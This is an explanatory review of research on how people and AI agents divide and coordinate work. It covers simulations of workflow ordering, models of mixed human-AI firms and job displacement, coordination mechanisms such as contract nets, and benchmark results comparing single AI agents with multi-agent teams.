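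The way the comparison is set up also favours the expert. It includes only runs in which the person has already done well, and the person's payoff makes up half the joint score. Someone who resolves every step well therefore guarantees a joint payoff of at least 0.5, already above the 0.43 reported for the opposite order, even if the AI agent fails at everything.

The figure of 0.43 is hard to reconcile with the stated rules. Any random starting history is as likely as the same history with successes and failures swapped, and ties count as successes, so the average payoff should be at least 0.5. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is below 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Averages under 0.5 would make sense if ties had counted as failures, and Sen and Jakkaraju mention that an earlier version of their paper was inconsistent about ties. The simulation needs an independent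 rerun before anyone relies on the size of the reported payoffs.

The labels "human" and "AI" are also an interpretation. Real AI systems do not choose their next action by averaging a window of past results, and people use many rules besides favouring recent experience. Sen and Jakkaraju accept that a reader could treat the model as a comparison between two searchers with different memories. If the person in a particular workplace had the steadier memory, the model would imply that the opposite order is better.

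The simulation also assumes that search costs nothing and that the person follows the same rule however good the AI agent is. Both simplifications would matter to a manager. In *Who Should Do What?*, the effort people put into a task changes with the AI's accuracy. A central planner gives each task to the AI, to a person, or to an AI whose work a person reviews. If people check less carefully as the AI improves, adding a reviewer may help less than a model with a fixed rule predicts.

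Sen and Jakkaraju also tried the ordering on data from 33,860 company takeovers. They fitted statistical models to the earlier half of the deals and used them to predict how share prices responded to the later half. In the expert-first version, they chose five characteristics of a deal from existing theory, used three at a time, and let a statistical procedure refine each of the ten resulting models. In the machine-first version, the procedure searched all seven available variables and their combinations, then filtered them. Nine of the ten expert-first models predicted better than the machine-first model, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. Both approaches did slightly worse than simply predicting the past average, with an average error 0.17% higher for the expert-first models and 0.19% higher for the machine-first model. A statistical filter also stood in for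 the human reviewer. The exercise supports choosing variables with care, but provides little evidence about how people and AI agents work together.

### What should an organisation remember?

Wang simulated how an organisation learns which working arrangement to keep. The first simulation combined six ways of evaluating workflows with three kinds of memory: discarding old evidence, keeping all of it, or keeping only a recent window. In a stable environment, keeping all the evidence raised the net value per task by about 6% under one evaluation method, from 0.452 to 0.480. The value lost by choosing an inferior workflow fell from 0.029 to 0.002. But when the ranking of the workflows reversed, the accumulated evidence delayed the switch to the better one. A new AI model could cause such a reversal by making a previously unreliable workflow the best.

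The second simulation was about what a firm can learn when a person reviews an AI agent's work. Suppose both approve faulty code. They may have made the same mistake independently, or the person may have copied the AI agent's verdict. Wang shows that, with two reviewers, the public record can look identical either way. Hiding the AI agent's verdict until the person has decided would prevent copying, but it would not remove a mistake that both make for the same reason. Gathering extra evidence on which arrangement is better can cost more than the improvement is worth.

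Wang works at the company CataX AI, and the effect sizes come from simulated tasks. Wang also mapped 56 events from three changes to Flask, an open-source tool for building websites, to see what real records contain. Such records show when a review appeared but not whether another reviewer had read it. To estimate how often people copy an AI agent's judgment, a researcher would need a log of what each person had seen.

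### Checking a model against the world

A modeller has to verify that the program does what its description says, as the problem with ties illustrates. The modeller then calibrates the model by setting its parameters from data. For Sen and Jakkaraju's model, this could mean using work records to estimate how strongly people's recent results affect their next decision. To validate the model, the modeller compares its output with observations not used for calibration. Reproducing a familiar pattern, such as the department's overcrowded nights, is a weak test because different rules can produce the same pattern.

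A simulation may also assume an effect that readers could mistake for a finding. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models workers who delegate to AI with little effort and sometimes lose access to it. Because the model assumes that disuse erodes skill, a fall in the simulated workers' unaided performance is not evidence that delegation harms real workers. The paper uses its "stylized computational testbed" only to check whether its proposed measures can distinguish workers who build on AI help from those who merely depend on it.

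### Language models as stand-ins for employees

Some researchers now simulate people with language models instead of fixed decision rules, an approach called generative agent-based modelling. The researcher describes a person and a situation, and the model generates the person's response. The researcher therefore doesn't have to write a rule for every situation an employee might face.

*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) proposes building replicas of a firm's consenting employees to predict how each would respond to a workplace change before the firm introduces it. The replicas would change over a series of simulated workdays. The events they experience could come from tools such as Microsoft Teams or, if that data is unsuitable, from a language model that invents meetings and changes in workload. In the second case, the same kind of system would produce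 both the events and the reactions, so a good fit between them would be poor evidence about the real staff.

Larooij and Törnberg argue in their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), that language models make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse. As *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) summarises the objection, the models' hidden workings, randomness and cultural biases make results harder to understand, repeat and connect to evidence. Simulated people also tend to converge on an "average persona". That could matter a great deal in a firm where one employee in ten refuses to use AI agents and everyone else depends on that person's work. A simulation of moderately willing employees would miss the blockage even if it predicted the average attitude correctly.

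Another difficulty is that an agent's behaviour may come from habits acquired in training rather than from the simulated organisation. *MiniCorp* (2026), a simulated firm staffed entirely by AI agents, tests which is the case. An agent may quote a colleague's message in a proposal it would have made anyway, so the analysis has to establish what the message contributed. In one experiment, the chief executive and the advertising and finance leads were told to tolerate short-term losses in one run and given no such guidance in another. With only one run of each kind, chance could account for much of the difference.

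Researchers can reword the prompts to see how much the results change, or remove parts of an agent's design to see which ones matter. They can also use fixed rules for most of the simulation and language models only where a rule would be too crude. None of these steps shows that a simulated employee behaves like a real one.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, propose a more direct test in two stages. They first looked for the features that language-model agents needed to reproduce two well-known sets of experiments with people. One result was that third-party punishment, in which someone pays to punish a person who has wronged somebody else, makes the punisher appear more trustworthy. The agents reproduced this result only when they had distinct personalities and could reason about what others were thinking. Cross and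 colleagues then used the same agents to predict behaviour under new conditions. This second stage is the harder test, since a language model's training data may include descriptions of famous experiments. The new predictions still need testing on real people, and success in a laboratory game about punishment would not show that the same agents can predict how employees divide their work with AI.

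## When would mixed firms outcompete all-human or all-AI firms?

Most of the simulations above fix an organisation's members in advance. Competition can change who the members are, because a firm with a cheaper combination of people and AI can take its rivals' customers. Imas and colleagues model this process in *Organizing Intelligence*, where people and copies of one AI system sort themselves into competing firms. In equilibrium, active firms break even and no new firm could enter at a profit. The paper repeatedly describes its results as scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, not forecasts.

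### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if prices can coordinate everything. He answered that using markets has costs, because a buyer has to find a seller, agree on terms and enforce the contract. A firm avoids some of these costs by directing its own staff, but that has costs too. According to *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), Coase's rule places a firm's boundary where organising one more activity inside costs as much as buying it on the market. Economists later called the costs of using markets "transaction costs", although *Why Transaction Cost Economics Failed and How to Fix It* (2024) notes that Coase's article never defined them.

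Imas and colleagues focus on the costs inside the firm. Human limits, such as scarce attention and losing details at handovers, hurt a firm more as it grows, and AI copies might avoid them. Their model therefore includes each worker's ability to coordinate as well as their skills at particular tasks.

### Competence and coordination

The paper's main example has 14 people in three roles.

| Role | Number | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
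|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding skill, a, and average writing skill, b:

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

The harmonic mean stays low if either skill is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is also 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain from combining people with uneven skills "mosaic intelligence".

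Output per worker also depends on the number of members, m, and their average coordination, c:

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle factor represents the gains from dividing work more finely, which rise quickly at first and then level off. The constant φ sets their strength and equals 7/4 in the example. The last factor combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the loss from dividing attention among more people. As long as c is below 1, the loss outweighs the benefit, and this factor shrinks as the firm grows.

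To find the best size, take the logarithm of output per worker and set its derivative with respect to m to zero. This gives φ/(1+m)² = (1−c)/(1+m), so

m* = φ/(1−c) − 1

With φ = 7/4 and c = 3/4, the best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Better task skills raise output at every size but don't change the best size, because competence does not appear in the formula. Better coordination increases the best size.

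The twelve specialists therefore do best in two firms of six, each with three coders and three writers. They produce 13.8 units per person, or 165.3 in total. One firm of twelve has the same competence but produces 13.2 units per person, or 158.9 in total, so merging the two firms lowers output by about 4%.

In the paper, output is priced at 0.3 before AI arrives, and pay is measured in multiples of the cost of running one AI copy. Coders earn 1.49 when they work only with other coders and 4.13 when the writers join them, although nobody has become better at coding. The two coordinators would do worst on any individual test and would earn 0.70 working alone. In two teams of seven they earn 2.41, because they improve everyone else's coordination, and total output rises to 182.0.

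### When mixing pays

Two smaller examples in the paper show when people and AI work in the same firm. In both, φ is 1, an AI copy costs 1, and a person can earn 1 outside the industry. The output figures below are calculated with the paper's formula for equal numbers of people and copies, with every firm at its best size.

| | People | AI | Output per member, separate firms | Output per member, mixed firms |
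|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same skills, different coordination | Skills 1 and 1; coordination 0.8 | Skills 1 and 1; coordination 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.26 |
| Different skills, same coordination | Skills 2 and 1; coordination 0.6 | Skills 1 and 2; coordination 0.6 | 1.68 | 1.89 |

Mixed firms outcompete all-human and all-AI firms when humans and AIs have complementary skills, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. If they differ only in how well they coordinate, separate firms do better. Good coordinators are most valuable in a large firm of other good coordinators, and adding AI copies lowers the firm's average coordination ability.

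All-AI firms outcompete mixed and all-human firms if the AI is better than every possible combination of people in every ability, including coordination, and a copy of it costs no more than a person could earn elsewhere. People who would work for less than a copy costs may keep their jobs even if the AI is better at everything.

The advantage of mixed firms depends on how the model treats coordination. The model averages the members' abilities, as if a person handed work to an AI agent as easily as to another person. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that coordination costs may differ between two people, two AI agents, and a person and an AI agent. In the second example, mixed firms lose their advantage if working together lowers average coordination from 0.60 to about 0.44. A manager considering an AI agent with complementary skills would therefore also need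 to know how much is lost in handovers between it and the staff.

### Four kinds of AI

Imas and colleagues then add AI to the 14-person economy. Each copy costs 1, and a person who leaves the industry gets 0.25. Firms can sell in a large market, where demand has no practical limit, or in a niche market, where the price falls to zero once output reaches 200 units. The example uses four kinds of AI:

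- **Minimal AGI** (artificial general intelligence) matches the average person's individual competence and coordination.
- **Supercompetent AI** beats everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than the average person.
- **Supercooperative AI** has average task skills but a coordination ability above 1, so output per copy keeps rising as the firm grows.
- **Superintelligent AI** beats everyone at both tasks and also has a coordination ability above 1.

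| AI | Task skills | Coordination | Specialists employed, and pay | Coordinators employed, and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12 at 4.15 | 2 at 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 12 at 2.90 | 2 at 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 12 at 0.39 | 2 at 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 12 at 0.41 | 0.97 at 0.25 |
| Superintelligent | 12 | 1.05 | 12 at 0.27 | None |

Minimal AGI lowers pay without putting anyone out of work. AI-only firms can make the product for about 0.20 a unit, so the price in the large market falls from 0.30 to that level. Teams of coders and writers are still far more competent than the AI, but their product sells for less.

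With supercompetent AI, the coordinators move into AI firms in the large market, while the specialists form two all-human firms in the niche market. The coordinators now earn more than the specialists, because better coordination raises the output of very capable AI copies. The coordinators' firms are the example's clearest case of mixed firms built on human management.

Supercooperative AI removes much of this advantage. One giant AI-only firm supplies the large market, and about one of the two coordinators loses their job. In the niche market, human-only firms operate alongside a mixed firm. With superintelligent AI, both coordinators lose their jobs, but the specialists still have jobs in the niche market because they accept 0.27, barely more than they could get elsewhere. The paper places this result near the threshold of superintelligence and does not cover what happens as the AI improves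 further.

Part of the fall in specialists' pay reflects cheaper output. At the price that covers a firm's costs in the niche market, their pay would buy about 13.8 units of the product in each of the last three rows, the same as before AI. It would buy far less of anything whose price had not fallen.

### Gradual and sudden displacement

The example also follows two paths on which people lose their jobs as AI improves. On both paths, the paper raises people's outside pay from 0.25 to 1, which equals the cost of a copy, and keeps the other settings the same.

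| | Displacement inside a mixed firm | Displacement between firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI task skills | Rise from 3 to 3.4 | Stay at 4 |
| AI coordination | Stays at 0.96 | Rises from 0.80 to 1.04 |
| Specialists employed at the start | 4.58 | 12 |
| How they lose their jobs | Steadily, reaching zero near a skill level of 3.30 | All at once, near a coordination level of 0.852 |
| Specialists' pay | 1 throughout | Falls from 1.14 to 1 |

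On the gradual path, the specialists work in a single mixed firm. They raise its competence but lower its average coordination, since theirs is 0.75 and the AI's is 0.96. As the AI's task skills improve, the firm gains less from the specialists' competence and replaces them bit by bit. Employment falls from 4.58 to 2.39 by the time the AI's skill level reaches 3.15. (The model allows fractions of workers and firms.)

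On the sudden path, people end up in separate firms, where each person produces 13.78 units for a pay of 1. When the AI's coordination reaches about 0.852, a copy produces the same amount for the same money. Just above that threshold, AI-only firms can undercut every human firm, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. The warning would appear in the specialists' pay rather than their employment figures, because their premium over their outside option disappears on the way to the threshold, while all twelve still have jobs.

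The contrast between the sudden and gradual paths is less clear than the table suggests. By the time the gradual path begins, AI has displaced the human-only firms in the niche market and most of the specialists are out of work. The coordinators have no jobs at any point on either path. The results also come from numerical searches for profitable new entrants, at 47 points on the sudden path but only four on the gradual one, and no proof covers every point. Outside the model, contracts and notice periods would spread a sudden loss of jobs over time.

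Imas and colleagues show that better AI coordination can change the best arrangement from mixed firms to separate all-human and all-AI firms, so the same economy could see unemployment rise slowly and then jump.

### Would firms get larger or smaller?

In the main example, a firm's best size is 34 when average coordination is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per member. Imas and colleagues prove that, as the market grows, almost all output then comes from firms nearly as large as the market itself. Below 1, each firm's share shrinks towards zero as the market grows. If demand is limited, further improvements in coordination can eventually make the giant firm smaller, because it needs fewer agents to supply its customers.

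Hadfield and Koh had already suggested that firms could become much larger. They suggest that a firm's AI agents could learn from data from production and every copy could share the improvement. Lower coordination costs could also let one firm operate in many unrelated industries. They cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones. Andrew Koh co-wrote all three works, so they do not independently support each other. Hadfield and Koh also caution that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

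AI agents could push in the opposite direction by making markets cheaper to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, observe that AI agents may learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. They expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but do not predict that firms will shrink. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that the efficient firm may get smaller. It adds that knowledge now goes out of date faster, which makes a broad range of in-house skills more expensive to maintain.

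Under Coase's rule, AI agents could make firms smaller or larger, depending on whether organising work inside the firm or contracting it out costs less once both costs have fallen. Suppose a laboratory can test its samples in-house or buy the tests at the same basic price. Organising the work inside adds 3 units of cost and arranging a contract adds 4, so the laboratory does its own testing. If AI agents cut the inside cost to 2 and the contract cost to 1, it will buy the tests instead. If they cut the inside cost to 1 and the contract cost to 2, it will keep testing in-house and may bring in other work as well.

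Market costs may not fall as far as the technology allows. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which AI agents make so cheap that employers may receive too many to read. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. *The Headless Firm* accepts that a company's records and the systems built around them are costly to move, so the work that depends on them stays inside the company. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that a firm has to be able to defend the work it uses, whoever produced it. Our laboratory could therefore still keep a chemist to answer for a test result, even if it bought the test for almost nothing.

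*Organizing Intelligence* cannot settle this disagreement because its firms do not buy from one another. A firm of coders can improve its writing only by adding writers or AI copies. If it could buy writing cheaply from another firm, complementary skills would no longer be a reason to work in the same firm.

### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes intense competition. An outsider can propose to replace the whole industry, with new prices, new wages and side payments, and the proposal succeeds if nobody is worse off. An industry can therefore survive only if no alternative would produce a greater total surplus. Even the giant AI firm makes no profit. In reality, a monopolist could restrict output and raise prices, and nobody arranges side payments among all of an industry's workers and customers. Real concentrated markets would therefore probably be worse for customers than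 those in the model.

Workers in the model do not bargain. In a mixed firm, someone with the same abilities as the AI earns what a copy of the AI costs, and other people earn more or less depending on how their abilities compare. A union or a professional licence could raise pay above this level, while an employer with few rivals could keep it lower. The model also measures people's position only by jobs and pay, so it leaves out any influence they lose as firms need them less.

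Finally, a firm in the model can rent any number of identical copies at a constant price. If many firms wanted copies at once, a shortage of computing power could push the price up. If the price rose 10%, AI-only firms would become cheaper in the large market at a coordination level of about 0.889 instead of 0.852. A dominant AI supplier could also raise the price and keep part of the gain. Shahidi and colleagues think the supply of AI agents may become as concentrated among a few companies as the supply of the underlying models. Imas and colleagues themselves list regulation, competition between AI suppliers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts as likely obstacles to a single giant firm.

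### Early evidence

Some evidence suggests that complementary people outperform similar ones. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a test in which Imas and colleagues assessed 100 people in six subjects. Doing well in one subject was a weak predictor of doing well in the others, and complementary pairs did 32% better than random pairs. Infobae also notes that the researchers' employer sells AI. The test compared pairs of people, so it does not show that a person and an AI agent would gain as much from working together.

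Evidence about firms is harder to interpret. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups and have flatter hierarchies. They see this as a sign that AI's competence has advanced further than its ability to coordinate, which fits measurements of current AI teams. But we would also expect smaller firms if AI had made it easier to buy services from outside. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the startups replaced staff with AI copies or with suppliers.

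Jobs and earnings on online freelance platforms fell after generative AI arrived. The paper links this fall to the sudden path it describes, since people who work alone have no colleagues to coordinate with. But freelancers are also the easiest workers to stop hiring, so the same pattern could appear without any difference in coordination.

Ethan Mollick, who studies and teaches management, has made observations that support both sides. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, executives describe teams of two or three people that have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, while their companies struggle to benefit. The model would predict this if AI improved competence but coordination did not keep up, though the evidence comes from conversations rather than measurements. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick admits wrongly expecting that people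 would have to design how AI agents work together, and concludes that AI can learn to organise work too. Some of the examples involve a single agent, such as one that spotted a wrong project number in an email, so they provide little evidence about coordination between many agents.

Imas and colleagues propose measuring coordination directly by giving a task to more and more identical copies of an AI system, each with the same computing power, and recording how total output grows.

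## How is work assigned, and when does adding agents help?

In the test that Imas and colleagues propose, the benefit of extra AI agents will depend heavily on the task. Ten agents can search ten archives at once, but most of them will have nothing to do if each step of a job needs the previous step's result.

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. It collects methods for doing this from computer science, economics and organisation theory, and matches them to types of dependency. The table applies three of these types to the research department.

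| Dependency | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Both teams want the same machine-hours | First come, first served; a priority order; budgets; a manager's decision; bidding |
| Sequence | The scheduler needs both requests before it can allocate hours | A notice when the earlier step is done; a timetable; tracking of late steps |
| Parts that must fit | Team B's analysis program has to read Team A's data files | A standard format; asking the users what they need; designing both parts together |

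Malone and Crowston treat assigning work as sharing a resource, because an organisation's members have limited time. A firm can therefore use any remedy in the table's first row to decide who does a job. In 1983 Murray Turoff suggested that employees of a large organisation could bid for the internal projects they wanted to work on. Bidding takes a lot of communication, but computer networks have since made that much easier.

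### Four ways to assign a job

Under **command**, a superior chooses a member and sends an order, and the member reports back when the job is done. This takes only two messages, but the superior has to know who is able and free. In many all-AI teams, the superior is a lead agent that splits up the task, sends out the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent whose subordinates search for information in parallel.

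Reid Smith and Randall Davis developed the contract net protocol, a form of bidding, for computer networks around 1980. The manager of a job announces what it involves and what qualifications it requires. Members who want the job send bids stating their qualifications and availability. The manager awards the job to the best bidder, who does the work and reports back. The winner can also announce parts of the job to others.

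In **negotiation among peers**, no member has authority over the rest. One member makes a proposal, and another accepts it, refuses it or makes a counter-proposal. Groups of language-model agents often use a version called debate, in which each agent gives an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own.

Members can coordinate by writing to a shared board or codebase instead of messaging one another. One posts a job, and another marks it as taken and later posts the result. If two agents read the board at the same moment, both may take the same job. Malone and Crowston describe a similar fault in software that updates bank balances, where one process can overwrite a deposit that another has just added. A lock prevents this by letting only one agent at a time change an entry.

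Malone also helped build mathematical models of several such arrangements. Central assignment required little coordination, but the failure of one processor could do more damage. Decentralised markets withstood failures better but needed more communication. Giving each product its own staff required little communication but left some staff idle.

### One job, three bidders

Suppose Team A's latest results contradict an earlier run, and the head wants an explanation by noon. At nine o'clock the head announces the job to both teams' AI agents and to Team B's leader, who built the measuring instrument, and asks for bids by half past nine. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the head values a correct explanation at 10 units, and each bidder states its chance of finding one and what the work would cost.

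| Bidder | Ready by | Chance of success | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's AI agent | 9:45 | 60% | 1 | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 |
| Team B's AI agent | 9:50 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| Team B's leader | 11:30 | 90% | 3 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 |

The head awards the job to Team B's leader. The leader orders the team's agent to extract the instrument's readings, then compares them by hand. At 11:20 the leader reports that somebody recalibrated a sensor between the two runs.

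The contract took eight messages: three announcements, three bids, an award and a report. A direct order would have taken two, but the head might have given it to the wrong member.

When people and AI agents bid for the same work, a short deadline can shut people out even though no rule excludes them. An agent can bid within seconds, but a leader in a meeting could miss a one-minute deadline. The award also depends on the bidders' own estimates. If Team A's agent had put its chance at 80%, its expected value would have been 7 and it would have won. The protocol doesn't check such claims, so the head would need to record how accurate each bidder's estimates turn out to be.

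### How communication grows

A group of n peers has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, because each member can talk to n − 1 others and each link is shared by two members. If everyone communicates only with a lead, who is one of the n members, there are n − 1 links.

| Members | Links among peers | Links under one lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 45 | 990 | 44 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 79 |

A group with a lead needs fewer communication links, but all of them go to the lead. If the head of our department has an hour each morning to read reports and each takes ten minutes, the head can read six. The other members of a group of ten produce nine, so three have to wait, as do decisions that need the head's approval. Members also learn only what the lead tells them about one another's work. An AI lead reads much faster than a person, but it can still use only a limited amount of text at once.

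A shared board needs only one link per member, but it shifts the work to reading. If 45 agents each post one message and read everyone else's, they do 45 × 44 = 1,980 readings.

### Six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. The nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of all-AI team: agents with no contact, whose answers a program simply joined together; agents under a lead; peers who debated; and a hybrid with a lead and contact between peers. All designs had the same tools and prompts. The table gives each team's change relative to the single agent's average score.

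| Task | Single agent's score | Team with a lead | Agents with no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 0.318 | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −1% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 0.522 | −3% | −15% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | −50% | −70% |

Teams of agents that debated as peers did best on the web and office tasks, with gains of 9% and 6%. The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3%, but the results varied widely.

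The records of the agents' work help explain the extremes. In financial analysis, three agents could separately study news and regulation, company filings, and the effects on operations, and the lead then combined their findings. To craft an item in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, but the recipe took one search and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was necessary.

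Teams also needed more turns to reach an answer. A single agent took about 7, a team with a lead 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages, and it predicts 157 turns for ten agents. They concluded that with more than three or four agents, each has too little capacity left for reasoning. Their test of larger groups doesn't fit this limit well, because performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, peaked at seven agents.

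They describe one result as their most robust: extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The statistical evidence is weaker than this suggests. The single agent's score still predicted performance in a test that allowed for having only six task sets, but that mostly means that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for several. The term that measures whether a high score reduces the benefit of more agents did not pass that test. However, the threshold correctly sorted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set for bug fixing and command-line work, so it is a reasonable rule of thumb.

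The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold among agents with no contact, compared with 4.4-fold among agents under a lead. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

### Equal thinking budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues meant to give teams and single agents the same amount of computing, but their figures leave some doubt that they did. A single agent and a team with a lead had almost the same success rate, but the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). The amount they equalised therefore can't have included all the text the teams used.

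Tran and Kiela (2026), at Stanford, controlled the budget more directly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave a single agent and five all-AI team designs the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required linking several facts.

Their theoretical argument starts with C, everything the single agent can read, and Y, the correct answer. Team members pass on messages, M, which they write from C. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message based only on C cannot reveal more about the answer than C itself does, so

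I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A single agent could in principle write itself the messages that a team's members would exchange and then answer as the team would, so the best possible single agent can't do worse than the team. But this holds only if the agent uses its whole context perfectly. Real models overlook facts in long or confusing texts, so a team that handles such texts better could still outperform a single agent.

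The table shows average accuracy for three of the designs. In the chain, each agent works on one step and passes its result to the next agent.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 |

A budget of 100 tokens was too small for useful reasoning in any design. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. Its lead over debate almost disappeared at 10,000 tokens, though it used fewer tokens than debate.

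Tran and Kiela then damaged the text that a small model, Qwen3-30B, had to read. When they masked 30% of it or replaced 30% with random words, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the chain did better. When they added irrelevant sentences, the chain never overtook the single agent.

Each approach also got some questions right that the other missed. Of 1,175 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both got 265 right, the single agent alone got another 124, and the chain alone another 72. A checker that always picked the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%.

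The experiment used only text, no tools, and models from 2025 or earlier. Tran and Kiela also compared several later versions of Gemini without a token cap, and the single agent remained at least competitive with the chain and usually did slightly better.

### Planners, executors and verifiers

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can check one another's work. The software separated three roles. The planner read the full requirements but could not edit the code. The executor edited the code but saw only a short brief. The verifier read the requirements and the executor's evidence, then approved or rejected the result. A separate program graded the final work.

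*TeamBench* compared a team of agents with a fully informed single agent on 155 tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash. The team scored only 0.5 points higher, which could be chance. When *TeamBench* sorted the tasks into fifths by the single agent's score, the team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent in the lowest fifth and 8.8 higher in the next, but between 6.8 and 10.1 lower in each of the other three.

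Luck may explain some of that pattern. The fifth of tasks with the lowest single-agent scores includes some on which the agent was unlucky. A second attempt, by a team or by the same agent, would tend to do better on those tasks and worse on the ones where the agent had been lucky. Sorting the tasks by a separate set of single-agent runs would remove this effect.

The verifiers judged submissions poorly. Across teams that mixed models from different companies, they approved 49% of the submissions that the grading program failed, or 22% if a missing verdict counts as a rejection. In the 155-task comparison, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, while removing the planner lowered it by 2.4 points.

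*Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed other runs that the project had released, covering six models and 28 tasks, and reached a different result for verifiers. Removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. The two analyses differ in tasks, models and scoring, so neither establishes whether a verifier is worth having. They agree more closely on the team as a whole. Single agents often omitted the verifier's sign-off, and once *Global Coherence* stopped counting that as failure, the team passed 36.0% of tasks and the fully informed single agent 31.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

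Kim, Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with people, including 17 in which one person worked with two AI agents. Those 17 sessions lasted a median of three minutes and involved two recorded actions, and the person's side certified the work as passing in 16 of them. Teams of three people took 26 minutes and 39 actions. The study's 18 participants could choose their tasks and roles, so their choices may explain part of the difference. Even so, adding a human approver may do little if that person can approve the work with one click.

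### Searching for software flaws

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 AI agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and could choose where to search. Another agent decided which findings were valid and new. The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working independently on assigned sections of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

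The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3. But the independent agents had to search the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the cost per flaw comparable. The group's freedom to choose easier targets could therefore explain much of the difference. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom and budget.

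Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the larger group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Both methods together would have found more flaws than either alone. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to become a bigger advantage in future.

When agents search for flaws, one agent's miss does not spoil another's search. To study work with more dependencies, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in a shared codebase over 12 hours. For two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes merged into the game fell steeply as the group grew. With 80 agents, each model produced more than 870 proposals, most of which conflicted or were otherwise not merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to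 its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high merge rate.

Assigning roles made little difference, nor did telling the agents to obey one agent as chief executive, and all the games were bad. In an early trial, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their separate copies of the code. Identical agents that start work at the same time tend to make the same choice, so they may need someone to assign them different jobs.

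### Why the results differ

Task structure explains the clearest contrasts. Financial analysis and the search for flaws divide into parts that agents can work on separately, while crafting an item and building a game do not. Anthropic had already warned in its 2025 account of its research system that most coding offers less parallel work than research does. Finding flaws and building a game are both software work, so a manager should look at how the parts of a job depend on each other and not just at its subject.

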